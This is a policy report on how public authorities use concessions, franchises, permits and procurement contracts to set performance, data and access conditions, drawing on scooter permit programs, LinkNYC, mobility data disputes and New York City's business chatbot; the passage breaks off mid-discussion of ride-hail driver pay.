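# Using Concession and Permit Conditions to Govern the Behavior of AI Systems in Public Services

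## What are concessions and permits, and how can they set rules for AI?

In December 2014 New York City agreed to let a company named CityBridge install thousands of sidewalk kiosks, offer free Wi-Fi from them and sell advertising on their sides. As conditions of the agreement, CityBridge had to build in all five boroughs, pay the city half of its revenue or a guaranteed minimum, whichever was larger, and keep tobacco advertisements off the kiosks.

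Public authorities use concessions and permits to set rules for ferries, bus shelters, rental scooters and, more recently, driverless taxis. A company wants something that the authority controls, and in return the authority sets rules for how the company must behave. The rules bind only the company that accepts them. Some public bodies have also begun to use AI systems to deal directly with the public, for instance to answer questions about business regulations, and concessions and permits might be used to set rules for those systems too. These legal instruments differ considerably, and how well each would suit AI depends on how it works.

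### Four legal forms

A concession is a contract that lets a company run a public service and earn from its use, while the company bears the business risk. The European Union's *Directive 2014/23/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually known as the Concessions Directive, sets out this definition and covers concessions with an expected turnover of at least €5,404,000 over the life of the contract. The company's reward is the right to exploit the service, either alone or together with a payment from the authority. A contract counts as a concession only if the company takes on the operating risk, which means that under normal conditions it has no guarantee of recovering its investment and costs, and its possible loss is more than "nominal or negligible".

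Suppose a company spends €10 million on shared bicycles for a city. If the city guarantees it €10 million in income, the company cannot lose money and the contract is not a concession. If the city guarantees only €4 million and the rest must come from riders, the company could lose €6 million, so the contract qualifies as a concession. According to the preamble of the European Union directive, the risk has to come from the market, meaning that too few people want the service or that the supply fails to match what they want. The risk of managing the business badly does not count, because every contractor faces it. A contract can still be a concession if the city makes all the payments, as long as they depend on use, such as a fee per ride.

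Citi Bike, New York's bike-share system, works in roughly this way. Lyft runs it, members pay Lyft, and Lyft stands to lose if they stop riding. The city can still bargain over the price. In November 2026, it agreed with Lyft to lock in what members pay until May 2029, as CBS News reported in *Citi Bike members will have capped rides, fees through 2029*. Under the European rules, a concession must have a limited term. If it runs longer than five years, it may last only as long as the company could reasonably need to earn back its investment with a return. National law must also let the authority end the contract early in a few cases, such as when the contract has changed so much that the authority should have held a new competition.

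These rules may move into a single procurement regulation, which the European Commission announced on 10 September 2026 in *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*. The regulation would replace the concessions directive and two others. The law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in *From three Directives to one Regulation* that it would start to apply only two years after entering into force, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on it.

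A permit is official permission to do something otherwise forbidden. It comes with conditions and can be suspended or withdrawn. Seattle used permits for companies that wanted to leave rental bicycles around the city without docking stations. *General Provisions*, part of a guide for cities published around 2018 by the advocacy group Transportation for America, describes the pilot. The city offered up to four permits, and if it issued all four, each company could put out at most 5,000 bicycles. Under a permit, riders pay the company, and the company carries all the risk. The company may also pay the city. Santa Monica charged scooter companies $20,000 a year, plus $130 per device and $1 per device per day, so an operator with 1,000 scooters would have paid about $515,000 a year.

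A permit ends when it expires, when the city revokes it, or when the company leaves. The company's freedom to leave is the main legal difference from a concession. The EU directive on concessions excludes licences because a company normally asks for a licence and "remains free to withdraw", whereas a concession creates obligations that both sides can enforce. A city can fine a permit holder for blocking a sidewalk, but it usually cannot make the company keep operating there.

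In American usage, a franchise is a right to occupy public property to provide a public service. *The Rules of the City of New York* defines it as a grant to use the city's "inalienable property", which includes streets, parks and waterfront. One example is the franchise for CityBridge's LinkNYC kiosks, which offer free Wi-Fi funded by advertising. Under New York City's *Public Communications Structure Franchise Agreement*, as first signed, the guaranteed minimum payment rose from $20 million in the first year to $70.9 million in the fifteenth, and CityBridge would owe it even if it sold no advertising. The initial term ran to 24 June 2026, with an extension at the city's discretion. If such a franchise expires and is not replaced, the company loses all its rights under it and cannot claim any value for the franchise itself.

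"Concession" has different meanings in New York and Europe. New York's rules define it as a grant for the private use of city-owned property in return for more than an administrative fee, and they expressly exclude franchises. Under the European definition, the CityBridge deal would probably count as a concession, since the company runs a service for the public and may lose money on it. This report uses the European sense throughout because it is more useful for comparing services.

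Under a procurement contract, a public body pays a supplier for goods or services. New York City's chatbot for business owners is an example. Mayor Eric Adams's administration released it in the fall of 2023 to help owners check city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of a wider digital program named MyCity. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the foundations alone reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The city paid for the chatbot regardless of the quality of its answers, and users paid nothing. Many of the answers were bad, and in 2024 tests the bot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named the bot as a possible saving in a budget with a $12 billion gap, and the city had taken it down by 4 February.

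### Where the authority gets its hold

A company obeys an authority's conditions because the authority controls something the company needs, which can be use of the street, entry to the market, or money.

Franchises and many transport concessions are based on control of the street. CityBridge, for example, could not use the sidewalk without a franchise. A permit gives a government control of market entry, so a state can require permits for robotaxis even if it doesn't own the roads they use. Transportation for America advised cities to use this power openly, by allowing no shared scooters or bicycles without permission and by reserving the right to refuse a company because of its past conduct. Seattle controlled both market entry and the street, since its permits were permits to use the street. In procurement, the authority's power comes from money, and it uses that power by withholding payment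 or declining to renew the contract.

All of these forms of leverage are weaker than they look at signing. A public body that pays has leverage only if someone supervises the work. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that, after $100 million of spending, MyCity's project management and contract oversight had been poor. Control of the street can weaken too. In October 2026, as the mayor sought to lower Citi Bike prices, Duggan (2026), in *The Big Lyft*, reported experts' warnings that Lyft had gained considerable leverage over the city. Once people rely on a service, ending the contract takes it away from them, at least until a successor is ready. European law makes some allowance for this by letting an authority buy necessary extra services from its existing concession holder without a new competition if, for technical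 or economic reasons, it cannot switch and switching would cause serious inconvenience or duplicate costs.

### Performance, data and access

The conditions themselves fall into three kinds, and the CityBridge agreement has all of them.

A performance condition requires the operator to reach a measured result. CityBridge had to repair, remove or secure an unsafe advertising panel within four hours of learning of it, and to finish at least 4,000 advertising kiosks within four years. The agreement also included a schedule of liquidated damages for service failures, which are sums the parties fix in advance so that the city does not have to prove its loss each time.

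A data-sharing condition requires the operator to give the authority specified records of what it does. CityBridge owed the city an itemized revenue report every month and a fuller reconciliation twice a year. Without those records, the city could not have known whether it was receiving its half of the revenue. Authorities also need records to check whether operators are meeting most performance conditions.

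An access condition is a requirement to serve particular people or places. New York City's *Public Communications Structure Franchise Agreement Attachment SRV (Services)* set a number of kiosks for each borough, including 736 for the Bronx and 279 for Staten Island, and required 1,500 kiosks without advertising. Access conditions can be modest, and this one still gave Manhattan 3,900 of the 7,500 kiosks, more than half.

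Conditions can conflict. Transportation for America supported limits on fleets but warned that an overly tight cap may leave an operator with too few vehicles to meet a condition that it serve every part of a city fairly. Each condition also adds to the operator's costs, and a company that faces too many may decide not to operate in the city.

### Why a condition can go further than the law

Part of the CityBridge agreement only repeated the general law by barring advertisements that were false or promoted illegal goods. Other clauses went further, barring audio advertising, advertisements for electronic cigarettes, and alcohol advertisements within 200 feet of a school, day care center or house of worship. Electronic cigarettes were legal, but the city could keep advertisements for them off the kiosks without banning such advertising everywhere.

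Legislators have to justify a statute as a rule for everybody, including people who have asked the government for nothing. A condition applies to a company that has asked for something it had no prior right to, and the company can refuse the condition by giving up the request. An authority can therefore demand a four-hour repair time or monthly accounts, which no legislature would impose on businesses at large. Under the European Union directive, an authority may specify quality, safety, accessibility and even the process by which the company provides the service, but a requirement about the process must be linked to the subject of the contract and proportionate to its value and aims. A city could not easily use a bicycle concession to control the company's unrelated business.

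### What the parties cannot foresee

Economists call an agreement an "incomplete contract" if it does not settle in advance what happens in every possible situation. All long-term contracts are incomplete, partly because nobody can predict fifteen years of events and partly because writing down even the predictable ones would take too long. It therefore matters who decides when a situation is not covered. The CityBridge agreement specifies this for some situations. For example, the city would judge requests for new kinds of electronic advertising that the agreement did not cover case by case. If the two sides could not agree on which panels the city should have for its own campaigns, an arbitrator would choose between their proposals.

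Other gaps led to renegotiation, which economists have studied at length. The trade site Kiosk Marketplace reported that the city collected just under $43.4 million from CityBridge in the first two years against a guaranteed $42.5 million, so half of the revenue barely exceeded the guaranteed minimum. The parties then worked out an amendment, subject to approval by a city committee, that let CityBridge put off paying anything above the minimum until the last three years, at 10 percent interest, and invest the money in the meantime. This may have been a sensible response to a slow start, but it was a different deal from the one the city had put out to bid. In October 2026, *Let’s Be Honest. LinkNYC Has Been a Failure* (Samuelian, 2026) argued that the city had picked the wrong model from the beginning.

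A new agreement can still leave gaps. The November 2026 Citi Bike deal capped what members pay, but the mayor would not commit to more service. *Mamdani Won't Guarantee More Citi Bike Service* (Duggan, 2026) reported experts' concern that cheaper rides would increase demand on an already strained system.

An authority can generally fill a gap in a permit more easily than one in a concession. A city can rewrite permit conditions at the next renewal, perhaps within a year. Concession holders have a stronger claim to the original terms, and in Europe the authority may change them without a new competition only in listed cases, such as when the original documents include a precise review clause or when circumstances arise that "a diligent contracting authority" could not have foreseen. The Open Contracting Partnership warns procurement teams in *Contract clauses*, its guidance for governments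 that buy AI, that even the strictest contract is not a failsafe and that unrealistic demands on suppliers can end in long negotiations or failure.

### Public AI services and behavior requirements

A public AI service uses an AI system, run by a company or an agency, to deal directly with the public. The operator runs the service and the developer makes the AI model inside it. They may be different organizations, and a city may have a contract with only one of them. New York's chatbot was a public AI service operated by the city.

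A behavior requirement is a rule about what an AI system must or must not do in use, as distinct from how it is built. "The supplier must keep all data on servers in the United States" is not one. For a city assistant that answers questions from businesses and residents, three behavior requirements might read:

1. The assistant must not recommend an act that city, state or federal law forbids.
2. When the assistant states a legal rule, it must give a link to the official page on which the rule appears.
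3. When a user asks for a human being, the assistant must give the contact details of the city office responsible for the question.

The first would have covered the advice about tips and the bot's suggestion that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. The second relates to its lack of information about the minimum wage. After the press reports, city officials improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would answer, and added a notice telling users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. The notice put a duty on users rather than the operator, the reverse of a behavior requirement.

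Enforcing such conditions is harder than writing them. Someone must obtain the records needed to check whether the assistant complies, do the checking, and have a penalty that the operator would rather avoid. Cities have spent years working out how to do this for scooters, hired cars and robotaxis. Because AI services don't operate on the street, public bodies need to determine which of those mechanisms they could reuse.

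## How do cities tie a scooter company's permit to its performance?

Shared electric scooters, which riders unlock with a phone and leave wherever they finish, first appeared in North America in 2017. In March 2018 several companies put them on the streets of San Francisco, which had no permit for such a business. People rode them illegally on the sidewalks and left them where they blocked the way. In *FY25-FY26 Powered Scooter Share Permit Program*, the city's transport director, Tumlin (2024), recounts that the city responded by amending its transportation code and running a 12-month permit pilot. The city made the program permanent in 2019 and gave permits to four of eleven applicants that October.

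From then on, companies had to accept the city's conditions to operate in San Francisco. How strict a city can be depends partly on how many companies apply. By 2024 San Francisco had only two applicants, Lime and Spin, and it accepted both. A city with two applicants would lose perhaps half of its service by turning away a bad operator, far more than a city with eleven would.

### Seattle's rulebook

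Seattle has had dockless rental bicycles under permit since 2017 and added scooters in 2020. The Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) writes and enforces the permit conditions. Riders took 10.5 million trips in 2025, 67 percent more than the year before, according to SDOT's *Shared Micromobility Updates* (2026). The current rules date from April 1, 2026, when SDOT tightened parts of the April 2025 edition. That earlier edition, *Shared Micromobility Permit Requirements* (2025), shows in detail how the system worked.

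The 2025 edition allowed at most two companies and 20,000 scooters and bicycles in total. SDOT set a maximum for each company within that cap and required the company to keep at least half that number on the street. If a company fell short, SDOT could send a notice and, after fifteen days, give the unused places to another company. Without such a rule, a company could hold on to a large allowance just to keep a competitor out.

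The parking standard set deadlines. If someone reported a scooter as an obstruction hazard between 6 a.m. and midnight, the company had two hours to inspect it and move it if necessary. At night it had four hours, and for other parking faults it had 24. A scooter left in one place for more than seven days counted as idle, and the company had 48 hours to deal with it after a report. SDOT could also have the company mark no-parking areas in its app by satellite positioning (geofencing).

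SDOT relied heavily on the companies to check compliance. Every rider with a smartphone had to photograph the parked scooter before ending the trip. The company reviewed a sample of the photographs using a method SDOT had approved, and it had to warn, fine or suspend riders who parked badly. SDOT could ask for statistics on these reviews and could order the company to sweep particular streets. The public could report problems through the city's app, which gave SDOT evidence that the company did not control. The photographs show how the rider left the scooter, but not whether it was knocked over later. Seattle also requires trip records, a kind of demand that Uber's scooter business fought in court in Los Angeles.

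The 2026 changes extend the conditions from parking to riding. Companies must install technology that detects skidding, jumping and reckless riding on sidewalks, on half of the standing scooters by the second quarter and on all devices by the end of the year (SDOT, 2026). More than half of the fleet must now have seats. SDOT's *Alki Community Council Meeting* (2026) also lists higher parking fines, higher insurance requirements and a request for more devices in underserved areas. Lime is the only provider through 2026, which weakens one of the older sanctions because SDOT has no second company already in the city that could take over Lime's unused places.

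A company that performed poorly could face a fine or a cut to its fleet. *Shared Micromobility Program* (2026), a review by the consultancy Steer for Sacramento, compares Seattle's penalties with those of five other cities, using information from spring 2025. Seattle's fines for data violations ranged from $1,000 to $10,000. A company that put too few devices in the designated equity areas faced a $2,500 fine and a fleet cut of 500 devices.

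### Earning a larger fleet

Under an earned fleet increase, an operator may add vehicles only when its measured results meet a threshold. Under Seattle's 2025 permit rules, a company could apply for more vehicles based mainly on trips per device per day, which it had to sustain for at least three consecutive months in the previous year. One trip per device per day made it eligible for 1,000 more devices, and each additional half trip added 500, up to 4,500 at 4.5 trips. The company also had to be in good standing, and at least 10 percent of its trips had to begin or end in equity areas. SDOT counted bicycles and scooters separately.

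Suppose a company has 4,000 scooters and its riders take 10,400 trips a day from June to August. That is 2.6 trips per scooter, enough for the 2.5 step, so the company may ask for 2,500 more scooters and reach 6,500. If the extra scooters attract no new riders, the average falls to 1.6, which still qualifies the company for another 1,500. At 8,000 scooters the average is 1.3, which qualifies it for 1,000 more. It could keep qualifying until it had 11,000 scooters, when the average would drop below one. The same number of trips could therefore support a fleet almost three times as large. The table by itself made it easy to qualify for more scooters, although SDOT could refuse a request and the citywide cap still applied.

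The measure also rewards popularity more than good conduct. A scooter can make four trips a day and be left blocking a doorway after each one. Parking affected the decision only through the requirement that operators be in good standing, which SDOT judged itself. An operator could raise its average by deploying fewer scooters and placing them on the busiest streets, although the minimum fleet and the equity condition limited this.

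Two of the cities in Steer's interviews tied fleet size to performance, and running the scheme required two full-time employees plus interns. Steer found that this workload contributed to the cities' interest in having a single vendor. Seattle dropped the table of increases from its 2026 rules.

### San Francisco and Oakland

San Francisco also lets companies expand their fleets for good performance, but this is a weak incentive when they already have permission for more scooters than they want. In 2024 Lime and Spin could each operate 2,750 scooters, with a ceiling of 10,000 for the whole program. Tumlin reported that in April 2024 the two companies together had only about 3,120 scooters on the street, 57 percent of what they were allowed, and that each scooter made about one trip a day. In February 2020, before the pandemic, a similar number of scooters had each made 2.3 trips a day. Permission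 for more scooters can even be a burden, because the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *FY2025-FY2026 Powered Scooter Share Program Permit Terms and Conditions* require each company to keep more than half of its permitted fleet on the street for 25 days a month.

Lime's current permit, SFMTA's *FY2025-2026 Powered Scooter Share Program Permit (Extended)* (2026), allows 3,250 devices and runs from July 2026 to June 2027. Some increases do not depend on performance. SFMTA (2026) asked both companies to add up to 500 devices for a run of large events in 2026 because it expected public transport to fall short of demand.

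San Francisco's parking rules are stricter than Seattle's in some respects. Scooters must have a built-in lock for attaching them to a rack or another fixed object, and the company must move a badly parked scooter within two hours of a notice from the city. SFMTA (2022) described the agency's own team of eight inspectors, who were on the street generally seven days a week, and reported 13,776 parking citations for about 2.6 million trips, or 0.52 percent. Eight people can inspect only a small share of parked scooters, so this rate depends on where and how often they inspect, and it doesn't measure how often riders park badly.

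As a further check, SFMTA requires each company to give it a rider account with credit for at least five short rides a month. The account must work exactly as a member of the public's would, or the company faces penalties or the loss of its permit. Oakland similarly requires five free rentals per quarter for testing. A city could test an AI assistant in much the same way, by asking it questions as an ordinary user, and it would need the same guarantee that the company was not giving it a special version.

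Oakland left more to the judgment of its staff. The City of Oakland's *Dockless Vehicle Share Program 2023-2024 Terms and Conditions + Permit Application* (2023) let a company request more vehicles every week, up to its maximum. Staff considered trips per vehicle per day, trips in disadvantaged areas and the number of parking violations, but the terms set no thresholds for these factors. A company in Seattle could calculate in advance what it was eligible for, though Seattle's table did not count parking directly as Oakland did. Oakland gave companies three hours to resolve a complaint and required them to upload a photograph as proof when the complaint came through the city's reporting system.

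### What a permit costs

The fees vary at least as much as the rules. The table below applies the rates that Steer gathered in spring 2025 to an imaginary company with 1,000 scooters and 500,000 trips a year, or about 1.4 trips per scooter per day. It leaves out one-time application fees, bonds and fines.

| City | Annual permit fee | Fee per scooter | Fee per trip | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
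| Oakland | $30,000 | $64 | $0.10 in metered parking zones only | $94,000 plus metered parking |
| Minneapolis | $1,000 | $100, with tiers | none | about $101,000 |
| Seattle | $316 | $150 | none | $150,316 plus hourly review charges |
| Sacramento | $2,220 | $104 | $0.10 | $156,220 |
| Santa Monica | $20,000 | $104 | $0.20 | $224,000 |
| Long Beach | $25,000 | $75 | $0.25 | $225,000 |

Santa Monica's total is less than half of what the same company would have paid under the city's earlier formula, which included a daily charge per device. Seattle's fee does not depend on use, so it takes a larger share of the revenue from a scooter that is seldom ridden. Long Beach charges more as trips increase, which lowers the fee for a company with few rides but adds a charge for each additional ride.

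Operators in all the cities complained to program managers about the combined burden of fees, insurance, theft, vandalism and the minimum number of vehicles. One city in Steer's review lost an operator in 2024 after the company asked to deploy fewer vehicles than required and to concentrate on one type. Fines can cost operators more than fees. San Francisco charged $100 to $150 per parking citation in 2021 and 2022. At those rates, the 13,776 citations would have cost the companies 50 to 80 cents per trip, more than all of Long Beach's fees in the table.

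Another complaint is that short permits give a company little reason to build a warehouse or train permanent staff, since it may have to leave in a year. Oakland's permits lasted one year, and the city could end them at any time, giving the company 30 days to remove its vehicles.

Cities have a reasonable answer to part of this. SDOT notes that permit fees, not taxpayers, cover the cost of running Seattle's program. Oakland justified annual changes by the need to adapt to new technology and priorities, and Seattle's new riding-detection rule is an example of what a city can add when it isn't bound to old terms. But San Francisco has eased some of its terms. It raised the parking fine from $100 to $150 in March 2022, according to SFMTA's *Shared Mobility Response Type*, then introduced a discount a year later. SFMTA's *Safe Micromobility Parking Incentive Policy* reduces each citation by $75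 if the company responds to at least half of the city's notices within an hour. In 2024 the agency also moved to two-year permits.

### What the evaluations found

The longer permits followed the advice of Fehr & Peers, a transport consultancy that San Francisco had hired to review its program. The firm's *Powered Scooter Evaluation Report* (2023) draws on trip and citation records for 2022, a mid-2023 survey of 582 riders and interviews with officials in six other cities. The consultants counted 1.7 million rides, or 1.7 per scooter per day. Without scooters, about a third of the riders would have walked, a quarter would have taken a ride-hail car and another quarter public transport. Only 6 percent would have driven alone. The consultants recommended keeping the permit system, attracting a third company and considering two-year terms. They also advised the city to keep its existing parking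 discount, because most of the other cities avoided fining operators, partly out of concern for the operators' finances.

The survey went out through the companies' apps, with ride credit as a reward, so it could not reach pedestrians or people who had stopped using scooters. Some of the trip data also look doubtful. The average trip fell from 1.74 miles in July to 0.59 in August and stayed there for the rest of the year, for all three companies then operating. A change in how the companies recorded distance seems more likely than riders of all three services changing their habits in the same month.

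Fehr & Peers concluded that sidewalk riding violations were much more frequent on streets without bicycle lanes and recommended building more of them. That conclusion depends on excluding the Embarcadero, the waterfront road where most of the citations occurred. Elsewhere, only 84 of 234 sidewalk citations were on streets with any bicycle facility. With the Embarcadero included, the figure is 501 of 683, almost three-quarters. The consultants had a reason to exclude an unusual street, and officials in other cities also told them that safer lanes worked best. But the citations alone are weak support for the recommendation, since they partly reflect where inspectors stood.

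The effect of the parking discount is also hard to isolate. Tumlin credited it with faster removal of scooters that blocked the way. The discount began in March 2023, one month after Bird, one of the three operators, left San Francisco. If Bird had been slower than the others, the average response time would have improved without any discount.

Austin later reduced its fleets under new rules and compared the year before with the year after. Community Impact's *Austin reports decreased e-scooter use, regulations to be updated this summer* (2025) gives the city's figures for the years ending in March 2024 and March 2025. Downtown, the number of vehicles fell by 44 percent but trips fell by only 11 percent, so the average vehicle made nearly 60 percent more trips. Citywide, the number of vehicles fell by almost a third and trips fell by nearly 125,000. Downtown trips fell by more than 220,000,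 so trips in the rest of the city must have risen. Requests for the city to deal with problems such as bad parking fell.

This is fairly good evidence that Austin had more scooters downtown than its riders needed, but poor evidence that riders learned to park, because fewer scooters would produce fewer complaints even if riders parked as badly as before. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *Electric Scooter Enforcement Program* (2024) also shows that trips were falling before the new rules, from 3.7 million in 2022 to 2.9 million in 2023. To isolate the effect of one condition, a city would have to introduce it in some districts first and compare them with the rest. Neither San Francisco's evaluation nor Austin's comparison was designed this way.

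### Paris ends its scooter service

Paris ended rental scooters despite setting strict conditions for the companies. Companies began placing scooters there in 2018, and within about a year a dozen operators had about 20,000 on the streets. In 2020 the city held a tender, judged bidders on safety, environmental record and maintenance, and chose Lime, Dott and Tier, with a limit of 5,000 scooters each. Riders had to park in marked bays, and the companies used geofencing to slow scooters to 10 kilometers an hour in hundreds of zones. On April 2, 2023, the city asked residents to vote for or against rental scooters. About 89 percent voted against, although only about 7.5 percent of registered voters took part. The city let the contracts end on August 31.

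The conditions may have failed, since people still met scooters on sidewalks and saw two riders on one machine. Or the conditions may have worked on what they covered, mainly the number of scooters, their speed and where they were parked, and residents objected to something else. The ballot had only one question, so it cannot show which explanation is right, and because turnout was so low, it mostly measured the opinion of people who cared enough to vote.

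Before the Paris vote, the operators had offered to check riders' ages and fit license plates so that the police could identify offenders, which suggests that they too saw rider behavior as the main gap. A permit binds the company and affects riders only through what the company can detect and punish. Paris kept rental electric bicycles, some from the same companies and on the same streets, so the objection was probably not to private firms using public space in general. Part of it may have been plain dislike of scooters, which no performance condition could have changed.

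This means operators can rely less on good performance to keep their permits. SFist's *City Extends Lime, Spin Permits But Doesn't Address Widespread Complaints* (2026) reports that San Francisco's transport board voted in May 2026 to extend both companies' permits despite a sharp rise in parking complaints. In Paris, the three winners of the tender lost their business there through a referendum question that did not mention their performance.

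## What data must operators hand over, and can cities rely on it?

A city needs the company's records to check most permit conditions. It has to decide how much detail to demand, how to protect the riders who appear in the records, and what to do when the figures are wrong.

### What a scooter company sends

In 2018 the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) created the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a common format for exchanging records between company and city computers. A nonprofit, the Open Mobility Foundation, took over the project in November 2019. The project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *mobility-data-specification*, describes six connections between the two sides. Through the Provider connection, the city's system retrieves recent or historical trips and vehicle positions from the company's system. Through the Agency connection, the company's system sends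 the city a message whenever something happens, such as the start of a trip. Through the Policy connection, the company's software can read the city's rules, including where riders may not park.

The records cover each vehicle's location, status and battery charge, and each trip's start, end and route, but not the rider's name. In Los Angeles, companies had to send the start and end of every ride in real time and the route within 24 hours, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (Hurwitz, 2022). An early version of the format also required location updates every five seconds, but the developers later dropped that requirement (Open Mobility Foundation, *Releases*).

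Suppose a city pulls a scooter company's records for one Tuesday. The records show 3,150 scooters at noon, 150 over the company's limit of 3,000. Riders took 4,410 trips that day, or 1.4 per scooter. Of those trips, 265, or 6 percent, began in districts that the city wants the company to serve, short of the required 10 percent. If a resident reported a scooter on a wheelchair ramp at 9:10 and the records show that it didn't move until 11:40, the company missed a two-hour deadline for moving it. The records are less useful for judging how well someone parked, because satellite positioning is often off by several meters, and a scooter that appears to be in a rack may be lying across the ramp beside it.

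LADOT wanted to do more than check records afterwards. It expected the city would soon be able to tell a company and its customer in real time that a scooter was outside a proper parking area, and perhaps stop the customer from ending the trip there (LADOT, 2018).

The project reports that more than 200 cities and public agencies in 21 countries use the format. POLIS (2026), a fact sheet from a network of European cities, gives a figure of over 200 providers in over 1,200 cities. The 1,200 figure probably includes every city where those companies operate, whether or not the city asks for the data.

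### Uber refuses in Los Angeles

Los Angeles passed its scooter ordinance in September 2018 and started the pilot program in April 2019. All eight companies with permits had to send trip data in real time, including Uber, which rented out scooters and electric bicycles through its subsidiary Jump. Together the companies ran about 32,000 vehicles and provided about a million trips a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. suspends Uber's permit to rent out electric scooters and bikes*.

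Uber resisted the rule for months. Supported by several privacy organizations, it argued that the rule amounted to government surveillance, because trip data could show, with little analysis, where people live, work, socialize or worship. City officials answered that they needed the data to see which companies were exceeding their fleet caps or letting people ride in prohibited areas, and that they could not trust the companies to regulate themselves. They added that the other permit holders were complying.

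In October 2019 the city suspended Jump's permit and gave the company a few days to appeal or leave. Uber appealed and kept renting out its vehicles during the appeal. It also complained, with some reason, that the city had created the appeal procedure only the month before.

The hearing officer, David Shapiro, upheld the suspension on February 11, 2020. Smart Cities Dive reported that he noted Uber had no evidence of anyone using the data to identify riders, and that the city had not properly explained how the data would help it solve problems. Uber still lost because it had accepted a permit that required it to share the data. But a city that cannot explain why it needs data on individual trips has a weak case against collecting less.

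Uber's spokesman told reporters that the company could supply aggregated data in near real time, according to KTLA. Totals would have been enough for planning and for a rough check on fleet size, but they would not have shown whether a particular scooter had gone through a prohibited area. The city would also have had to trust the company's calculations, which it was trying to avoid.

Uber took the dispute to federal court in March 2020. That May it transferred Jump to Lime as part of an investment in Lime, and it no longer had scooters in Los Angeles to report on. The most important court ruling on the data rule came instead from a rider's lawsuit.

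### The rider's case

Justin Sanchez rode scooters to work, to friends' homes and to local businesses. He sued the city with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Sanchez argued that collecting the location data was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, whatever the city did with it later. The complaint described the locations as precise to 1.11 centimeters. That figure is the size of the seventh decimal place of a degree of latitude, so it reflects the number of digits in the data format, and the actual locations are much less precise. Sanchez's more serious allegation was that someone could identify riders by matching the anonymous trips with other data. He cited research in which two random points in time and place were enough to identify half of the people in a dataset.

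The district court dismissed the case in February 2021, and a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal in May 2022. Under American law, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no such expectation about information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as the checks they write through a bank or the phone numbers they dial. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United States*, where the government had obtained 127 days of a man's cell phone locations without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit had to decide whether scooter trips were more like the bank checks or the phone locations.

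The judges compared the scooter trip records to bank checks rather than to phone location records. A phone reveals its location just by being on, but Sanchez chose to rent a scooter each time, knowing that the company had to track the ride to charge for it. A phone also stays with one person almost continuously, while a scooter passes to a new rider after each trip. And unlike scooters, phones are close to indispensable in modern life. On matching trips with other data, Hurwitz quoted an earlier Supreme Court case's statement that "an inference is not a search."

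The court ruled before either side had presented evidence, so nobody tested how easily a person could find Sanchez in the city's records. It didn't decide whether the collection would have been reasonable if it had counted as a search. It also didn't decide whether the city had broken California's electronic privacy statute, because the state attorney general can bring such a suit but an individual can't. The law firm ZwillGen adds in *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) that police might still need a warrant to get a named customer's trips from a company.

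The ACLU of Southern California sought an injunction to end the collection and storage of precise locations, and warned that authorities' access to such data can lead to racial and gender-based violence. *Brief of Amici Curiae Seven Data Privacy and Urban Planning Experts* (Albert and Kortz, 2021) supported the rider. A 2020 evaluation of Uber's California ride-hail records gives their concern some technical support. Privacy Analytics, the company that did the evaluation, tried several ways of disguising the trips and concluded that none meaningfully lowered the risk of identifying people. However, the evaluation concerned cars, and Uber had an interest in the result because it was resisting publication.

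Although scooters change hands, as the court noted, trip records can still identify riders. If a scooter leaves the same house at about 8:05 every weekday and stops beside the same clinic, anyone who knows who lives in the house can pick out the trips, even if the scooter is different each day. Cities have a fairly secure right to collect the records, at least in the western states, but they also have good reason to be careful with them. The court's reasoning would also fit less well with a service that people can't easily avoid, such as an AI assistant that a company runs as the main way to apply for benefits.

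### Ways to protect riders

The simplest protection is to collect less data. A city doesn't have to use every MDS connection, and the Open Mobility Foundation encourages cities to publish a list of what they need the data for. Such a list would also have addressed the hearing officer's criticism of Los Angeles.

Another approach is to send the raw records to an independent analyst. When Seattle first had dockless bicycles, companies sent their trip records to the University of Washington, and the city received summaries. The analyst can check a company's totals against individual trips, so the city does not have to trust the company or hold records of everyone's movements itself. This costs money, and the analyst is another place the records could leak from. It also works better for periodic reports than for urgent tasks, such as getting a scooter removed from a ramp within two hours.

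Aggregation replaces exact details with broader ones. In August 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* required ride-hail companies to round times to the nearest half hour before publication, so a pickup at 8:07 is published as 8:00. It also let them remove exact coordinates and drivers' names, but it left the census block of each pickup and drop-off public, and in a city a census block is often a single street block. Downtown, dozens of other rides may share that block and half hour, but a ride at three in the morning on a quiet street may be the only one. Rounding therefore gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to identify, unless the publisher also merges or withholds groups with very few trips.

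Deletion periods limit how far back anyone can look. A city may need a scooter's exact position until it has settled a fine and any appeal, perhaps for a few months, but it can plan bicycle lanes from street totals that it keeps indefinitely. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court was particularly troubled that the government could retrace a person's movements years later, and deletion prevents this. Deletion also removes the evidence an auditor would need to find an old false report, so a city would want to audit the data before deleting it.

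Privacy protections such as rounding times to the nearest half hour would be harder to apply to the logs of a public AI service, because people may type their names, illnesses and debts into a benefits assistant.

### New York's trip records and driver pay

Ride-hail companies have generally given cities very little data. A San Francisco transport official told Mission Local (2023) that New York City was the only exception. Since 2019, New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), which licenses the industry, has required companies such as Uber and Lyft to submit detailed monthly records of trips, drivers' app sessions and vehicle locations. It used these records to enforce minimum pay for drivers whom the companies do not treat as employees.

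The pay formula had to deal with the time drivers spend waiting for a request or driving to a pickup. TLC measures this with a utilization rate, the share of drivers' working time or distance in which they have a passenger. If all drivers together are logged in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million, utilization is 50 percent. TLC divides the basic pay for a trip by that rate, so a trip worth $20 pays $40. The formula now uses separate rates for distance and time:

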